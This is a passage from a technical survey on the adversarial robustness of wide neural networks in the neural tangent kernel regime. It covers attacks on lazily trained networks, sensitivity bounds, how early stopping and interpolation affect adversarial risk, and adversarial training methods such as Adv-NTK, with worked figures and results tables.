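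In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained networks on PGD attacks and projected the weights back into the lazy set after every step. With 1,000 neurons and C₀ = 10, accuracy under attack collapsed once the perturbation exceeded about 5/√d, or 0.18 for full-size images of length 1. They then fixed the perturbation at 0.2 and varied how far the weights could move. Accuracy under attack was near zero for small movements, but the networks resisted the PGD attack completely once C₀ exceeded about 25. This is close to √d = 28 for 784 pixels, about where the theorem's argument should start to fail. They infer that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime. However, the 1/√m scaling still holds at C₀ = 25, so the result could also mean that the constant C₀ matters at realistic dimensions.

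### How nearly the two bounds meet

For random two-layer ReLU networks, the lower and upper bounds on the distance to the decision boundary are both of order ‖x‖/√d, up to a factor of (ln d)^1.5. The two theorems cover different networks, since the lower bound takes the width to infinity and the upper bound caps it. A first-order estimate gives the same scaling. For an input of length 1, a wide random network's output is about 0.71Z, where Z is a standard normal variable, and its gradient has length about 0.71√d. The distance to the boundary is therefore about |Z|/√d, with a median of 0.67/√d, or 2.4% of the input's length for 784 pixels.

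For trained networks only the upper bound applies, so the boundary could lie much closer than 1/√d, and a lower bound has to come from certificates for particular models. Chen and colleagues' NTK certificate covers whole ℓ2 balls, so its radii can be converted to the same scale. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the average certified radius as a fraction of the image's length is roughly 0.75/√d for their SVM on zeros and ones, and roughly 2.4/√d for KRR with λ = 1000. These radii are of the same order as the distance at which theory predicts that attacks on lazy networks succeed. The comparison doesn't give upper and lower bounds on any one model's true radius, because the networks that Wang and colleagues attacked were trained differently and had a random initial output.

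If a network's neurons come in pairs with equal hidden weights and opposite output weights, the network starts as the zero function, so its initial gradient in x is zero everywhere. It therefore lacks the random initial gradient that the attack theorem relies on. The NTK interpolant assumes a zero initial function, so its robustness depends entirely on the gradient that comes from fitting the labels.

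### Sensitivity and the universal law of robustness

Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, study that fitted gradient. They define the sensitivity of a model f at a test input z as

S(z) = ‖z‖ ‖∇f(z)‖.

To first order, a perturbation of relative size δ can change the output by up to δ·S(z), where S(z) is the model's sensitivity at z. If outputs and S(z) are both of order 1, the model can withstand perturbations of a fixed relative size. If S(z) grows with the dimension or the number of training points, the relative size it can withstand shrinks. Multiplying the inputs by a constant leaves S(z) unchanged if the model is rescaled to match.

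For a minimum-norm interpolant with kernel K and coefficients αᵢ, the sensitivity at an input z is ‖z‖ times the norm of Σᵢ αᵢ∇K(z, xᵢ). The sum is the exact gradient of the fitted function, so it includes all the cancellation between training points that interval certificates lose.

Bubeck and Sellke's universal law of robustness, proved in 2021, gives a lower bound on a model's Lipschitz constant. If a model with p parameters fits N noisy labels more closely than the noise level, and its d-dimensional inputs have length 1 and satisfy a concentration condition called isoperimetry, then its Lipschitz constant is at least of order √(Nd/p). Keeping that constant of order 1 therefore takes about Nd parameters, compared with about N to fit the labels at all. For MNIST's 60,000 training images, Nd is 47 million.

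The law gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness. Its bound falls to zero as p grows, so it does not constrain an infinitely wide network. Distinguishing one wide model from another requires analysing the fitted functions.

### Random features and the NTK

Bombari and colleagues analyse two models. The first, random features, trains only the output weights of a two-layer network with k hidden neurons, so it is a finite-width version of the NNGP model. The second, a finite-width NTK model, has 2k neurons that start in pairs whose outputs cancel, and it trains only the hidden layer, which has p = 2kd parameters. In both cases the inputs have length √d and mean zero and satisfy a strong concentration condition.

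For random features, once k is large enough compared with N and d to interpolate the data, the sensitivity is provably at least of order N^(1/6), no matter how much larger k becomes. This result requires that the activation φ be smooth and have a nonzero average slope under a standard normal input, that the labels contain independent noise, and that N be much smaller than d^1.5.

The proof first writes the gradient at z as a matrix A(z) times the vector of labels. Independent noise in the labels makes the gradient's length at least proportional to the overall size of A(z). The proof then splits A(z) into the inverse kernel matrix and an "interaction matrix", which measures how the gradient of the test input's features aligns with the training features. Finally, it calculates the size of the interaction matrix, which is proportional to the square of the average slope of φ. When N is larger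 than d, this gives a lower bound of order d/√N, and the condition N ≪ d^1.5 makes this at least N^(1/6).

If the activation's average slope isn't zero, the kernel contains a term proportional to ⟨z, xᵢ⟩, whose gradient is equally large at every z. For an even activation, such as φ(t) = t², that term disappears. The leading dependence is then on ⟨z, xᵢ⟩², whose gradient is small when z and xᵢ are nearly orthogonal, as unrelated inputs usually are in high dimensions.

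For the NTK model with an even activation, Bombari and colleagues prove an upper bound. If N is at most of order k, then

S(z) = O(log k · √(Nd/p)).

This matches the universal law up to the logarithm, so the model is robust in their sense as soon as the law allows. They also say it resolves a conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj that some two-layer networks reach the limit, although they measure sensitivity at a typical input rather than the largest slope anywhere.

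One theorem bounds the sensitivity of random features from below, and the other bounds that of the NTK from above. Together they rank the two models with high probability for a random test input. Both theorems concern the exact gradient, so a loose verifier can't reverse this ranking, although it could reverse Chen and colleagues' ranking by certified radius. But the result is asymptotic, and a gradient at one point doesn't exclude a steep region nearby, so neither theorem certifies any given image.

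The ranking may also depend more on the activation than on which layer is trained, because the random-features theorem excludes even activations and the NTK theorem requires them. Bombari and colleagues tested both models with both kinds of activation, on synthetic data and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On the synthetic data, as the models grew, sensitivity levelled off with tanh and kept falling with the even activation t² in both models. In the NTK model, the tanh plateau was about ten times as high as the values for t². The image datasets showed a similar difference. These results don't show that an NTK model with an ordinary activation is more robust than random features.

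An even activation function also limits what the NTK model can learn. The model's features are the same for x and −x, so it gives both inputs the same label and can't represent a linear classifier. Chen and colleagues' certificate uses a ReLU kernel, which the guarantee doesn't cover because ReLU isn't even.

The theorem also assumes that k is at most of order d. A sensitivity of order 1 then requires N to be at most about d, so on MNIST the result would cover fewer than a thousand training images. Bombari and colleagues describe the limit on k as purely technical and leave wider networks to future work.

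### Low sensitivity and a distant boundary

To first order, the relative distance to the boundary is |f(z)|/S(z), so a small gradient puts the boundary far away only if the output is not also small. Bombari and colleagues assume outputs of order 1, but their condition on the data makes that assumption hard to satisfy at new inputs. Under that condition, a function with Lipschitz constant L rarely differs from its mean by more than a few multiples of L. For inputs of length √d, a sensitivity S of order 1 everywhere means that L is of order 1/√d, so the outputs at new inputs are nearly equal.

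If the mean output is well away from zero, the classifier gives almost every new input the same label. If the mean is near zero, the outputs and the relative distance to the boundary are both about 1/√d. This argument is heuristic, because the theorem bounds the gradient only at a typical input. But it agrees with the geometric upper bound and suggests that the NTK result doesn't avoid the 1/√d scaling on such data. Real classes may be better separated than the condition allows, in which case a classifier could have both low sensitivity and large outputs.

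### Width, depth and initialisation

Results on width and depth seem to contradict each other partly because they use different measures of robustness. The table shows four such measures for the same random two-layer ReLU network in the limit of large width, with inputs of length 1.

| Measure | Approximate size | Effect of doubling every output |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the boundary in the worst direction (median) | 0.67/√d | None |
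| Distance along a fixed direction | Order 1 | None |
| Sensitivity | 0.71√d | Doubles |
| Average change under random noise, per unit of noise | 0.56 | Doubles |

None of these values depends on the width once the network is wide. Worst-case measures depend on d, while those for a fixed or random direction do not. Measures of output change also depend on the scale of the outputs, which doesn't affect the label.

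Zhu, Liu and colleagues, in *Robustness in deep learning*, use the last measure in the table. They define perturbation stability as the average of |⟨∇f(x), x̂ − x⟩| over inputs, random weights and points x̂ drawn uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius ε around x, so a smaller value is better. For lazily trained ReLU networks with L layers, width m and o outputs, they prove upper bounds on this average divided by ε, up to constant factors:

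| Initialisation | Variance of the hidden weights | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| He | 2/m | √(L³m/d)·exp(−m/L³) + √(o/d) |
| LeCun | 1/m | The He bound times (1/√2)^(L−2) |
| NTK, as they define it | 2/m | √(L³m/o)·exp(−m/L³) + 1 |

In each case the bound first rises with width, then falls and approaches a constant. The first term peaks at a width of about L³/2 for a network with L layers, which is 500 for ten layers. The bound grows polynomially with depth under He and NTK initialisation and shrinks exponentially under LeCun initialisation. Zhu and colleagues found the same patterns in networks trained on MNIST, with widths from 16 to 16,384 and depths from 2 to 10.

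He and LeCun initialisation differ mainly in scale. The networks have no biases, and the only difference is that He initialisation makes each layer's weights √2 times as large. With the same random draw, the two networks therefore have identical decision boundaries before training, and the LeCun network's outputs are smaller by a factor of 2^(L/2). This is consistent with De Palma and colleagues' bound, which doesn't depend on the variances. Scale matters during training because the labels have a fixed size. A network with smaller initial outputs keeps less of its random function relative to the labels, which should reduce the leftover gradient that Wang and colleagues' attack exploits.

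Zhu and colleagues also study training outside the lazy regime, using two-layer networks with very small initial weights. Their bound for the early stage of training falls towards zero as the width grows. But in a ReLU network without biases, f(x) equals ⟨∇f(x), x⟩, so if the gradient vanishes, the output does too. The bound therefore describes networks that have hardly begun to fit their labels. Their experiments are better evidence, since fully trained non-lazy networks had much lower values than lazy ones on MNIST.

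Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, reach a less favourable conclusion about width. For a network with H layers, they prove that the input gradient of the loss is at most of order √(mH) in the NTK regime, and they use this to explain why wider networks are more vulnerable. But an upper bound that grows with width doesn't show that the gradient grows. In the two-layer network above, the gradient stays near 0.71√d at any width, and Zhu and colleagues' bound on the average change also levels off.

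Wu and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence than the lemma, though they concern adversarially trained networks of ordinary size rather than infinitely wide ones. The paper uses "perturbation stability" differently, to mean the share of images whose predicted label, right or wrong, stays the same under attack, so here a larger value is better. An image counts towards accuracy under attack only if its prediction is both stable and correct. The experiments varied the width of a 34-layer network and the weight λ on the robustness term in the training loss, using CIFAR-10 and ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255.

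| λ | Relative width | Accuracy without attack | Stable predictions | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% |
| 6 | 5 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% |
| 6 | 10 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% |
| 18 | 1 | 70.1% | 74.6% | 47.0% |
| 18 | 5 | 80.0% | 73.8% | 55.4% |
| 18 | 10 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

At a fixed λ, wider networks had slightly fewer stable predictions but were more accurate without an attack. Going from width 1 to width 5, the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of stability. Going from 5 to 10, this was true at λ = 18 but not at λ = 6. The best λ rose from 9 to 12 to 18 as the width increased, so comparing networks at one fixed λ can understate how robust the wide ones would be with proper tuning.

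## Early stopping and interpolation under adversarial risk

Sensitivity and distance to the boundary measure how easily a model's output changes, but not whether the output was accurate before the attack. Adversarial risk includes both the error present before the attack and the error the attack adds. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, by Hou, Peng and Yang, uses adversarial risk to compare wide networks whose training is stopped early with those trained until they fit every label.

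### Adversarial risk

The setting is regression. Inputs X lie in the unit cube [0, 1]^d, and each label is Y = f\*(X) + ξ, where f\* is the unknown true function and ξ is random noise with standard deviation σ. A learning method turns n such examples into an estimate f̂. Its adversarial risk at perturbation size r is

R(f̂) = E[ max (f̂(x′) − f\*(X))² over all x′ in the cube with ‖x′ − X‖₂ ≤ r ],

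where the average runs over test inputs and training sets. With r = 0, this is the ordinary mean squared error. The attacker moves the input but the correct answer remains f\*(X), so even a perfect estimate has positive risk. If f\*(x) = x in one dimension and f̂ = f\*, the attacker can always cause an error of r, and the risk is r².

### Smoothness and the NTK

How much f\* can change within a ball depends on how smooth f\* is. Hou and colleagues measure this smoothness with the Sobolev index s. For a whole number s, the Sobolev space contains the functions whose derivatives up to order s have a finite mean square. The definition extends to fractional s by writing the function as a mixture of waves and requiring the squared amplitudes, weighted by (1 + |ω|²)^s at frequency ω, to have a finite integral. A larger s therefore requires the amplitudes to fall faster at high frequencies.

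A kernel also determines how smooth a function must be to have finite ‖β‖. For a kernel that depends only on the distance between inputs, ‖β‖² sums, over all frequencies, the function's squared amplitude divided by the kernel's amplitude. The Laplace kernel has a sharp peak at zero distance, so its amplitudes fall only as 1/|ω|^(d+1), and dividing by them gives the Sobolev weight for s = (d + 1)/2, which is 3 for five-dimensional inputs. The ReLU NTK shares this smoothness. Hou and colleagues prove that for fully connected networks with a bias, the functions with finite ‖β‖ are exactly those with Sobolev index (d + 1)/2. For these functions, ‖β‖ and the Sobolev norm agree up to constant factors.

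### The best achievable rate

The minimax rate describes the estimator that does best against the least favourable f\*. For functions whose Sobolev norm is below a fixed limit, Hou and colleagues show that the adversarial risk of this estimator is, up to constant factors,

r^(2·min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

The term in n is the usual error from having only n noisy examples. It shrinks faster for smoother functions and more slowly in higher dimensions. The term in r comes from the true function changing within the ball, and more data cannot remove it. A function with s above 1 typically changes by an amount of order r, which gives r², while a rougher one can change by r^s. Peng and Yang had found the same two-part structure for the largest error over all inputs (*Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, 2024), and they extended it to averaged errors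 in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025).

For d = 5, s = 3 and n = 10,000, the sampling term is 10,000^(−6/11), or about 0.0066, which equals r² at r ≈ 0.08. More data reduces the risk when r is below this value, but the change in the true function dominates when r is above it. With a million examples, the crossover falls to r ≈ 0.02. These figures leave out the constant factors, which the theorem does not give.

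### Early stopping as a ridge penalty

Hou and colleagues initialise the network so that its output starts at zero. In the infinite-width limit, gradient flow on the average squared error gives, at time t,

f̂ₜ(x) = K(x, X) **K**⁻¹ (I − exp(−t**K**/n)) y.

Along an eigenvector of **K** with eigenvalue μ, the network has by then fitted a fraction 1 − exp(−tμ/n) of the labels' component. KRR fits a fraction μ/(μ + λ). If λ = n/t, the two fractions are similar:

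| Eigenvalue μ, as a multiple of n/t | Fitted by gradient flow | Fitted by KRR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 91% |

Both methods fit the directions with large eigenvalues and mostly leave out those with small eigenvalues, where a smooth f\* has little signal but the noise is just as strong. Training for longer has the same effect as lowering λ.

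For a true function with s > d/2, Hou and colleagues prove that stopping at t\* = n^((d+1)/(2s+d)) achieves the minimax rate. In the example, t\* is about 150, which corresponds to λ ≈ 66. The proof splits the error under attack into two parts:

f̂(x′) − f\*(X) = [f̂(x′) − f̂(X)] + [f̂(X) − f\*(X)].

The second bracket is the error without an attack, and earlier work had shown that early stopping makes it as small as possible. The first bracket is the change in the fitted function within the ball. Its largest squared value, averaged over test inputs, is at most a constant times r² (or r^(2s) if s is below 1) times the squared Sobolev norm of f̂. At t\*, this norm stays bounded as n grows, so the fitted function varies no faster than the true one, up to a constant factor.

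The formula for t\* does not contain r, so one can choose the stopping time without knowing the size of the attack. However, the formula depends on s, which is rarely known. Hou and colleagues also give a version of ridge regression that selects its penalty from the data without knowing s, though this increases the risk by a logarithmic factor.

### Why the interpolant's risk diverges

As t grows without limit, the network becomes the minimum-norm interpolant, which passes through every noisy label. Consider a test input whose perturbation ball contains k training inputs. At each of them, the interpolant equals f\*(xᵢ) + ξᵢ, so an attacker can move the test input to the one with the largest noise value. For Gaussian noise, the largest of k values grows like σ√(2 ln k), and its square like 2σ² ln k. The number of training inputs in a ball is proportional to n·r^d. If that quantity grows without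 limit, then for large n

R(f̂) ≥ D·log(n·r^d),

where D is a constant that depends on d, σ and the size of f\*.

This divergence is slow. The largest of 10 standard normal values averages about 1.5, the largest of 1,000 about 3.2, and the largest of a million about 4.9. Hou and colleagues prove a lower bound on the risk that grows logarithmically with the amount of data, although they sometimes describe the risk as infinite.

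The argument does not depend on the NTK or the minimum norm. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove that every interpolating method incurs this extra risk, and that the best ones incur no more. The extra risk is the average, over test inputs, of the largest squared noise value among the training points in the ball. For small r it is of order n·r^d, roughly the chance that the ball contains a training input. The table compares it with the minimax terms for d = 5, s = 3, n = 10,000 and σ = 1, again without constants.

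| Perturbation size r | Change in the true function | Sampling error | Extra cost of interpolating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.0066 | 0.00003 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0066 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0066 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.0066 | order 1 |

Interpolation adds almost no risk under very small perturbations, but it accounts for most of the risk by r = 0.1. Once the added risk exceeds the size of f\*, an estimate that always predicts zero does better.

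Fitting the labels only approximately does little to reduce the damage. Peng and Yang show that the damage is of the same order even if the fit is allowed an error of a fixed multiple of σ on each label. It disappears only when the allowed error is a sufficiently large multiple of √(log n), about the size of the largest noise value in the training set.

More data can also make an interpolating method less robust, because a ball of fixed size then contains more noisy labels. Peng and Yang call this the "curse of sample size". In a simulation with one input and r = 0.1, increasing the training set from 80 to 300 points raised the adversarial risk of an interpolating estimator from 1.23 to 2.25, but lowered the risk of a smooth estimator that did not interpolate from 0.19 to 0.12.

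### When the damage sets in

At time t, a fraction exp(−tμ/n) of the labels' component along the eigenvector with eigenvalue μ remains unfitted, so the smallest eigenvalue determines when the network is close to the interpolant. Hou and colleagues prove that this eigenvalue is proportional to the distance between the two closest training inputs. Two nearly identical inputs with different noise are the hardest to fit. Their theorem guarantees the logarithmic lower bound for every t above n^(1+6/d).

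In the example, that time is about 600 million, while the optimal stopping time is about 150. Much of this gap arises because the proof allows for rare training sets in which two inputs are unusually close. The closest two of n random inputs are typically about n^(−2/d) apart, so a time of order n^(1+2/d), or 400,000, should usually be enough, up to a logarithmic factor. The risk can also rise long before the network has fitted the last direction.

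Hou and colleagues used the exact NTK formula to compute the risk throughout training on one-dimensional synthetic data, five-dimensional synthetic data and a medical dataset with ten variables, for r = 0, 0.02 and 0.05. In every case the risk fell and then rose. It rose steeply in one dimension and levelled off in the other two cases. They take all three results as support for the lower bound, but the bound can't explain the rise in five dimensions. Even with 400 training points, the largest number they list, a ball of radius 0.05 contains fewer than 0.001 points on average. The rise there is probably ordinary overfitting, since the curve for r = 0 has the same shape.

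Peng and Yang found a clearer difference between the two kinds of risk in a network with three hidden layers that predicts cars' fuel consumption. With two input variables, training from epoch 30 to epoch 1,000 raised the median ordinary error by 14%, while the median error under ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.1 more than doubled. The error under perturbation was lowest at epoch 20, and the ordinary error was lowest at epoch 30. In theory, the two risks have the same stopping time only up to a constant factor, so in practice robustness may require stopping earlier.

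### The spiky kernel

The ordinary NTK interpolant is also inaccurate without an attack. Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, prove that with ReLU NTKs in a fixed dimension, its mean squared error does not go to zero as n grows. They then construct a kernel whose interpolant is accurate on average, which makes it possible to separate the two failures. The kernel adds a narrow spike to a smooth kernel K:

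k(x, x′) = K(x, x′) + ρ·exp(−‖x − x′‖/γ).

If the width γ is much smaller than the distances between training inputs, the spikes add only ρI to the kernel matrix, so the coefficients α = (**K** + ρI)⁻¹y are the same as for KRR with λ = ρ. Away from the training inputs, the spikes vanish and the prediction is the KRR prediction g(x). At a training input xᵢ, the spike adds ραᵢ, which equals the KRR residual yᵢ − g(xᵢ).

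Hou and colleagues use the width γ = n^(−3/d), which is 0.004 in the example. Less than a ten-millionth of the cube lies within that distance of a training input, so a random test input almost never lands on a spike. But with r = 0.2, an attacker can search a ball that contains about 17 training inputs on average, if the inputs are uniform and the ball lies inside the cube, and can choose the one with the most noise. The spiky interpolant therefore has the same logarithmic lower bound as the ordinary one.

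(Their spike height, ρ = n^(−1/5), seems too small for accuracy in five or more dimensions, because it corresponds to a ridge penalty in the range where Haas and colleagues' own results rule out convergence. A constant height avoids the problem, and the lower bound under attack holds for any height.)

Haas and colleagues also built a network version by adding a small, high-frequency sine wave to the ReLU activation. The network interpolated noisy two-dimensional data with nearly optimal test error. Peng and Yang's theorem means no such architectural change can fix the adversarial risk while the network still fits the noise.

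### Regularised and unregularised models compared

Chen and colleagues' ranking of KRR fits by certified radius could reflect how tight their certificate is rather than how robust the fits are. The results on adversarial risk avoid this problem because they bound the risk itself, from above for the early-stopped network and from below for the interpolant. The lower bound relies on an actual attack, which moves a test input onto a noisy training input. With noisy labels and enough data, a suitable amount of regularisation therefore makes a kernel model more robust than no regularisation does.

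More regularisation isn't always better, because stopping well before t\* leaves part of f\* unfitted, which also raises the risk. The theorems cover squared-error regression, so they don't help to place the SVM in the ranking either. They are asymptotic, with unknown constants, and they average over test inputs, so they give no safe radius for any particular input. For finite networks, the bound on the difference from the NTK formula shrinks only as the width to the power −1/12, up to a logarithm, so making the bound ten times smaller takes a network about 10¹² times as wide.

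In classification with labels of ±1, an interpolant misclassifies every training input whose label is wrong. An adversary can then cause an error at any test input of the same true class whose perturbation ball contains one of these inputs. Because this label noise is bounded, the argument gives a constant lower bound on the squared error instead of a growing one. If all the labels are correct, it gives no lower bound.

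### Interpolation in high dimension

These results are compatible with Bombari and colleagues' sensitivity bound of order √(Nd/p), up to a logarithmic factor, which allows an interpolating NTK model to be robust, because the two analyses differ in how many training inputs an attacker can reach. Hou and colleagues fix the dimension and let n grow until every ball contains many training inputs. Bombari and colleagues let the dimension grow too, and their bound guarantees a sensitivity of order 1 only when there are at most about as many training inputs as dimensions. If 784 training inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere in 784 dimensions, the nearest one to a test input is typically about 1.3 times the sphere's radius away, so a perturbation of 10% of the input's length is far too small to reach it.

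The two results also measure different things. Sensitivity at a typical test input, far from all the training inputs, can be small even if the function changes sharply near each training input to fit its noisy label. Peng and Yang likewise note that high dimension makes interpolation less harmful. The perturbation size at which the risk stops converging is of order n^(−1/d). For 10,000 examples, n^(−1/d) is 0.0001 in one dimension, 0.16 in five and 0.4 in ten.

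Interpolation can still be unsafe in high dimension. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, study linear models with more parameters than examples, in cases where the minimum-norm interpolant is accurate on average. They prove that this interpolant is always vulnerable to attack, even if the true function is robust. A linear model can fit noise using many directions in which the data hardly vary. This barely affects predictions on ordinary test inputs, but it lengthens the weight vector, and an attacker can perturb the input in those directions. Hao and Zhang also show that, under some conditions, no ridge penalty makes both the ordinary and the adversarial risk small. Training on attacked inputs may work better. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, find that it can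 give linear classifiers near-optimal risk under moderate perturbations, even when the classifiers fit noisy labels.

The noise argument is probably weak for MNIST zeros and ones. Almost all the labels are correct, and most balls around test digits probably contain no training image even at a radius of 0.026 per pixel, the largest average certified radius in Chen and colleagues' ranking. If the minimum-norm interpolant really is less robust on that task, its behaviour between training images is a more likely cause than label noise.

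## Training for robustness in the infinite-width limit

Early stopping lowers a wide network's adversarial risk even though the network trains only on clean inputs. Adversarial training is a more direct method that, at every step, perturbs the training inputs to increase the current network's loss and then updates the weights to reduce the loss on those perturbed inputs. Another method penalises the size of the network's input gradient at the training examples. Both methods become simple enough to analyse when the kernel stays fixed.

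### Convergence of adversarial training

In *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) proved that adversarial training of a wide network reaches a low loss, measured against the best achievable robust loss. The robust loss is the average, over the training examples, of the largest loss in each example's perturbation ball. They assume that the loss is convex, Lipschitz and smooth in the network's output, that all inputs and perturbed inputs have length 1, and that the balls of differently labelled examples don't touch.

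In practice, training uses whatever perturbations an attack such as PGD happens to find, and these may be far from the worst ones. The proof allows for this. Let Lₜ(W) be the average loss of a network with weights W on the perturbed inputs that the attack finds at step t. A wide network is almost linear in its weights near initialisation, so Lₜ is almost convex there. For any fixed weights V in that region, this gives approximately

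Lₜ(Wₜ) − Lₜ(V) ≤ ⟨∇Lₜ(Wₜ), Wₜ − V⟩.

By a standard argument from online learning, the average of the right-hand side over many steps becomes small, even though the loss function changes at every step. The loss Lₜ(V) is at most the robust loss of V, which assumes the strongest possible attack. So at the best step, the loss under the training attack is at most ε above the lowest robust loss of any network in the region.

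For a ReLU network with H hidden layers, the proof lets each layer's weights move a distance of at most R/√m and requires a width m of order R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷. With R = 1, ten layers and ε = 0.1, this width is 10²³, ignoring constant factors. A two-layer network with a smooth activation needs a width of only about R⁴/ε², where R now limits the distance that all the weights together may move.

This result is useful only if the region contains a robust network. Gao and colleagues assume that some function with a finite norm in the NTK's feature space fits every label to within ε throughout the perturbation ball around its input, an assumption that holds for many activations. They show that a wide enough two-layer network can approximate this function with weights a distance R from initialisation. R depends on the data, the balls and ε, but not on the width. It can grow exponentially with the input dimension,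 so they describe this part of the result as only qualitative guidance.

The attack by Wang, Ullah and colleagues on lazily trained networks and the assumption that a robust network exists near initialisation can both hold, although they noted that the two might conflict. The two-layer network here starts with paired neurons, so it lacks the random gradient that their attack uses, and R may grow with the dimension.

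The convergence theorem covers only the training examples and the attack used in training, so it doesn't certify test inputs, and a stronger attack could still succeed.

### The capacity that robust fitting needs

Gao and colleagues also studied how flexible a set of classifiers must be to fit data robustly, measuring flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way. Suppose that for any n points more than 2δ apart, with any labels, the set contains a classifier that gives the correct label throughout the ball of radius δ around every point. Its VC dimension is then at least of order nd, where d is the input dimension. A four-layer network with about n parameters and a VC dimension of order n ln n is enough to fit the points alone. For the MNIST training set, nd is 47 million and n ln n is about 660,000, ignoring constants.

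The universal law of robustness gives the same parameter count by a different argument. Neither result constrains an infinitely wide network. The VC bound also covers every labelling of the points, and real labels may be much easier to fit robustly than arbitrary ones.

### Why long training can undo the gain

During adversarial training, the test accuracy of finite networks under attack often peaks early and then declines. Rice, Wong and Kolter reported this in 2020 and called it robust overfitting. Fu and Wang (2023) proposed an explanation based on the NTK in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*.

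They replace the perturbation ball with a search of fixed duration. Starting from the training input xᵢ, the search follows the gradient of the squared loss for a time S at a rate ηᵢ. In the linearised model, they hold the network's input gradient at its initial value, ∇f₀(xᵢ). For a network with one output, the error f − y then grows exponentially during the search. By the end, it is the clean error multiplied by

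aᵢ = exp(ηᵢ S ‖∇f₀(xᵢ)‖²).

If the clean error is 0.2 and aᵢ is 3, for example, the error under attack is 0.6. The weight update uses this larger error but keeps the tangent features of the clean input, so the output at any input x moves at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) aᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

This is the equation for ordinary training with a weight aᵢ on each example. Let Ξ(t) be the diagonal matrix of these weights, accumulated up to time t. Fu and Wang give the average output over initialisations as

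fₜ(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (I − exp(−Θ(X, X) Ξ(t))) y.

Without an attack, every weight is 1 and Ξ(t) = tI, which gives ordinary training. (The formula is exact only if the ratios between the weights stay constant over time, because the derivation combines matrix exponentials that otherwise don't commute.)

The differential equation implies that, whatever the weights are, the change in the output at x equals Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹ times the change in the outputs on the training set. Once the network fits every label, its output at x is therefore the same as after ordinary training, and the weights affect only the path to that point. Fu and Wang call this "AT degeneration" and argue that early stopping helps because it preserves the influence of the weights.

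They allow an exception for large perturbations, because some examples' weights could then become negligible relative to others. But an attack that increases the loss never makes aᵢ smaller than 1. If Θ(X, X) has no zero eigenvalue, this lower bound drives every training error to zero, so the linearised model should have no such exception.

If all the weights are equal, adversarial training follows the same path as ordinary training, only faster. In this model, any other benefit of adversarial training therefore comes from differences between the examples' weights.

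This conclusion depends on how the model represents the attack. The gradient of the squared loss is proportional to the error, so the modeled attack barely perturbs an example once the network nearly fits it. Keeping the perturbation at a fixed size would require ηᵢ to grow without limit. A real PGD attack takes steps of fixed size and can still find large errors elsewhere in the ball, so training can continue past the ordinary interpolant.

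The proof that wide networks follow the linearised model takes the input dimension d to infinity along with the layer widths. Inputs then have a length of order √d while perturbations keep a bounded length, so the perturbations shrink relative to the inputs as 1/√d. This is why the model can ignore the change in the tangent features. That change could matter at a fixed dimension, and Gao and colleagues include it. The proof covers only a fixed training time and smooth activations.

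### Adv-NTK

Fu and Wang turned the formula into an algorithm called Adv-NTK, which they present as the first adversarial training method for infinitely wide networks. It treats the diagonal of Ξ as a set of free parameters, one for each training example and class:

1. Split the data into a set that defines the kernel machine and a validation set. In the experiments, these contain 10,000 and 2,000 images.
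2. Start with every parameter at zero, so the model's output is zero.
3. Attack a batch of validation images with PGD.
4. Change the parameters to reduce the squared error on the attacked images, and repeat from step 3.

The algorithm doesn't require the parameters to be positive or to match any real attack, so the fitted model may not correspond to any network that adversarial training could produce. The model is still a kernel machine with the ordinary NTK, but with new coefficients.

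The experiments used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. For comparison, Fu and Wang trained finite networks on PGD attacks for 20,000 steps with all 12,000 images, and computed the ordinary NTK interpolant from the same images. The table shows some of the test accuracies under a 10-step ℓ∞ PGD attack. Each cell gives the accuracy for perturbations of 4/255, then 8/255.

| Data and architecture | Finite network, adversarial training | NTK interpolant | Adv-NTK |
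|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 3 fully connected layers | 31%, 27% | 10%, 3% | 27%, 23% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 fully connected layers | 10%, 10% | 24%, 10% | 31%, 20% |
| CIFAR-10, 3 convolutional layers | 18%, 13% | 5%, 1% | 29%, 27% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 28%, 15% | 17%, 4% | 28%, 21% |
| SVHN, 5 fully connected layers | 20%, 20% | 25%, 9% | 36%, 25% |
| SVHN, 3 convolutional layers | 57%, 35% | 7%, 3% | 23%, 20% |
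| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 48%, 30% | 24%, 10% | 33%, 14% |

Adv-NTK is more robust to this attack than the interpolant in every row. The comparison with finite networks is less clear. On CIFAR-10, the ten-layer network scored exactly 10%, the accuracy of guessing, in all three runs, so its training had probably failed. The five-layer network on SVHN likewise scored 19.59% in every run. The finite convolutional networks that trained well on SVHN were much more robust than Adv-NTK.

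The table also uses the finite networks from the end of training. On CIFAR-10, Adv-NTK did not beat the best network found during adversarial training. Fu and Wang suggest that the non-linearity of finite networks provides extra robustness. The ResNets compared also differ in architecture, since the finite ones average their features over the image before the last layer and the infinite ones omit this step because computing that kernel takes too much memory.

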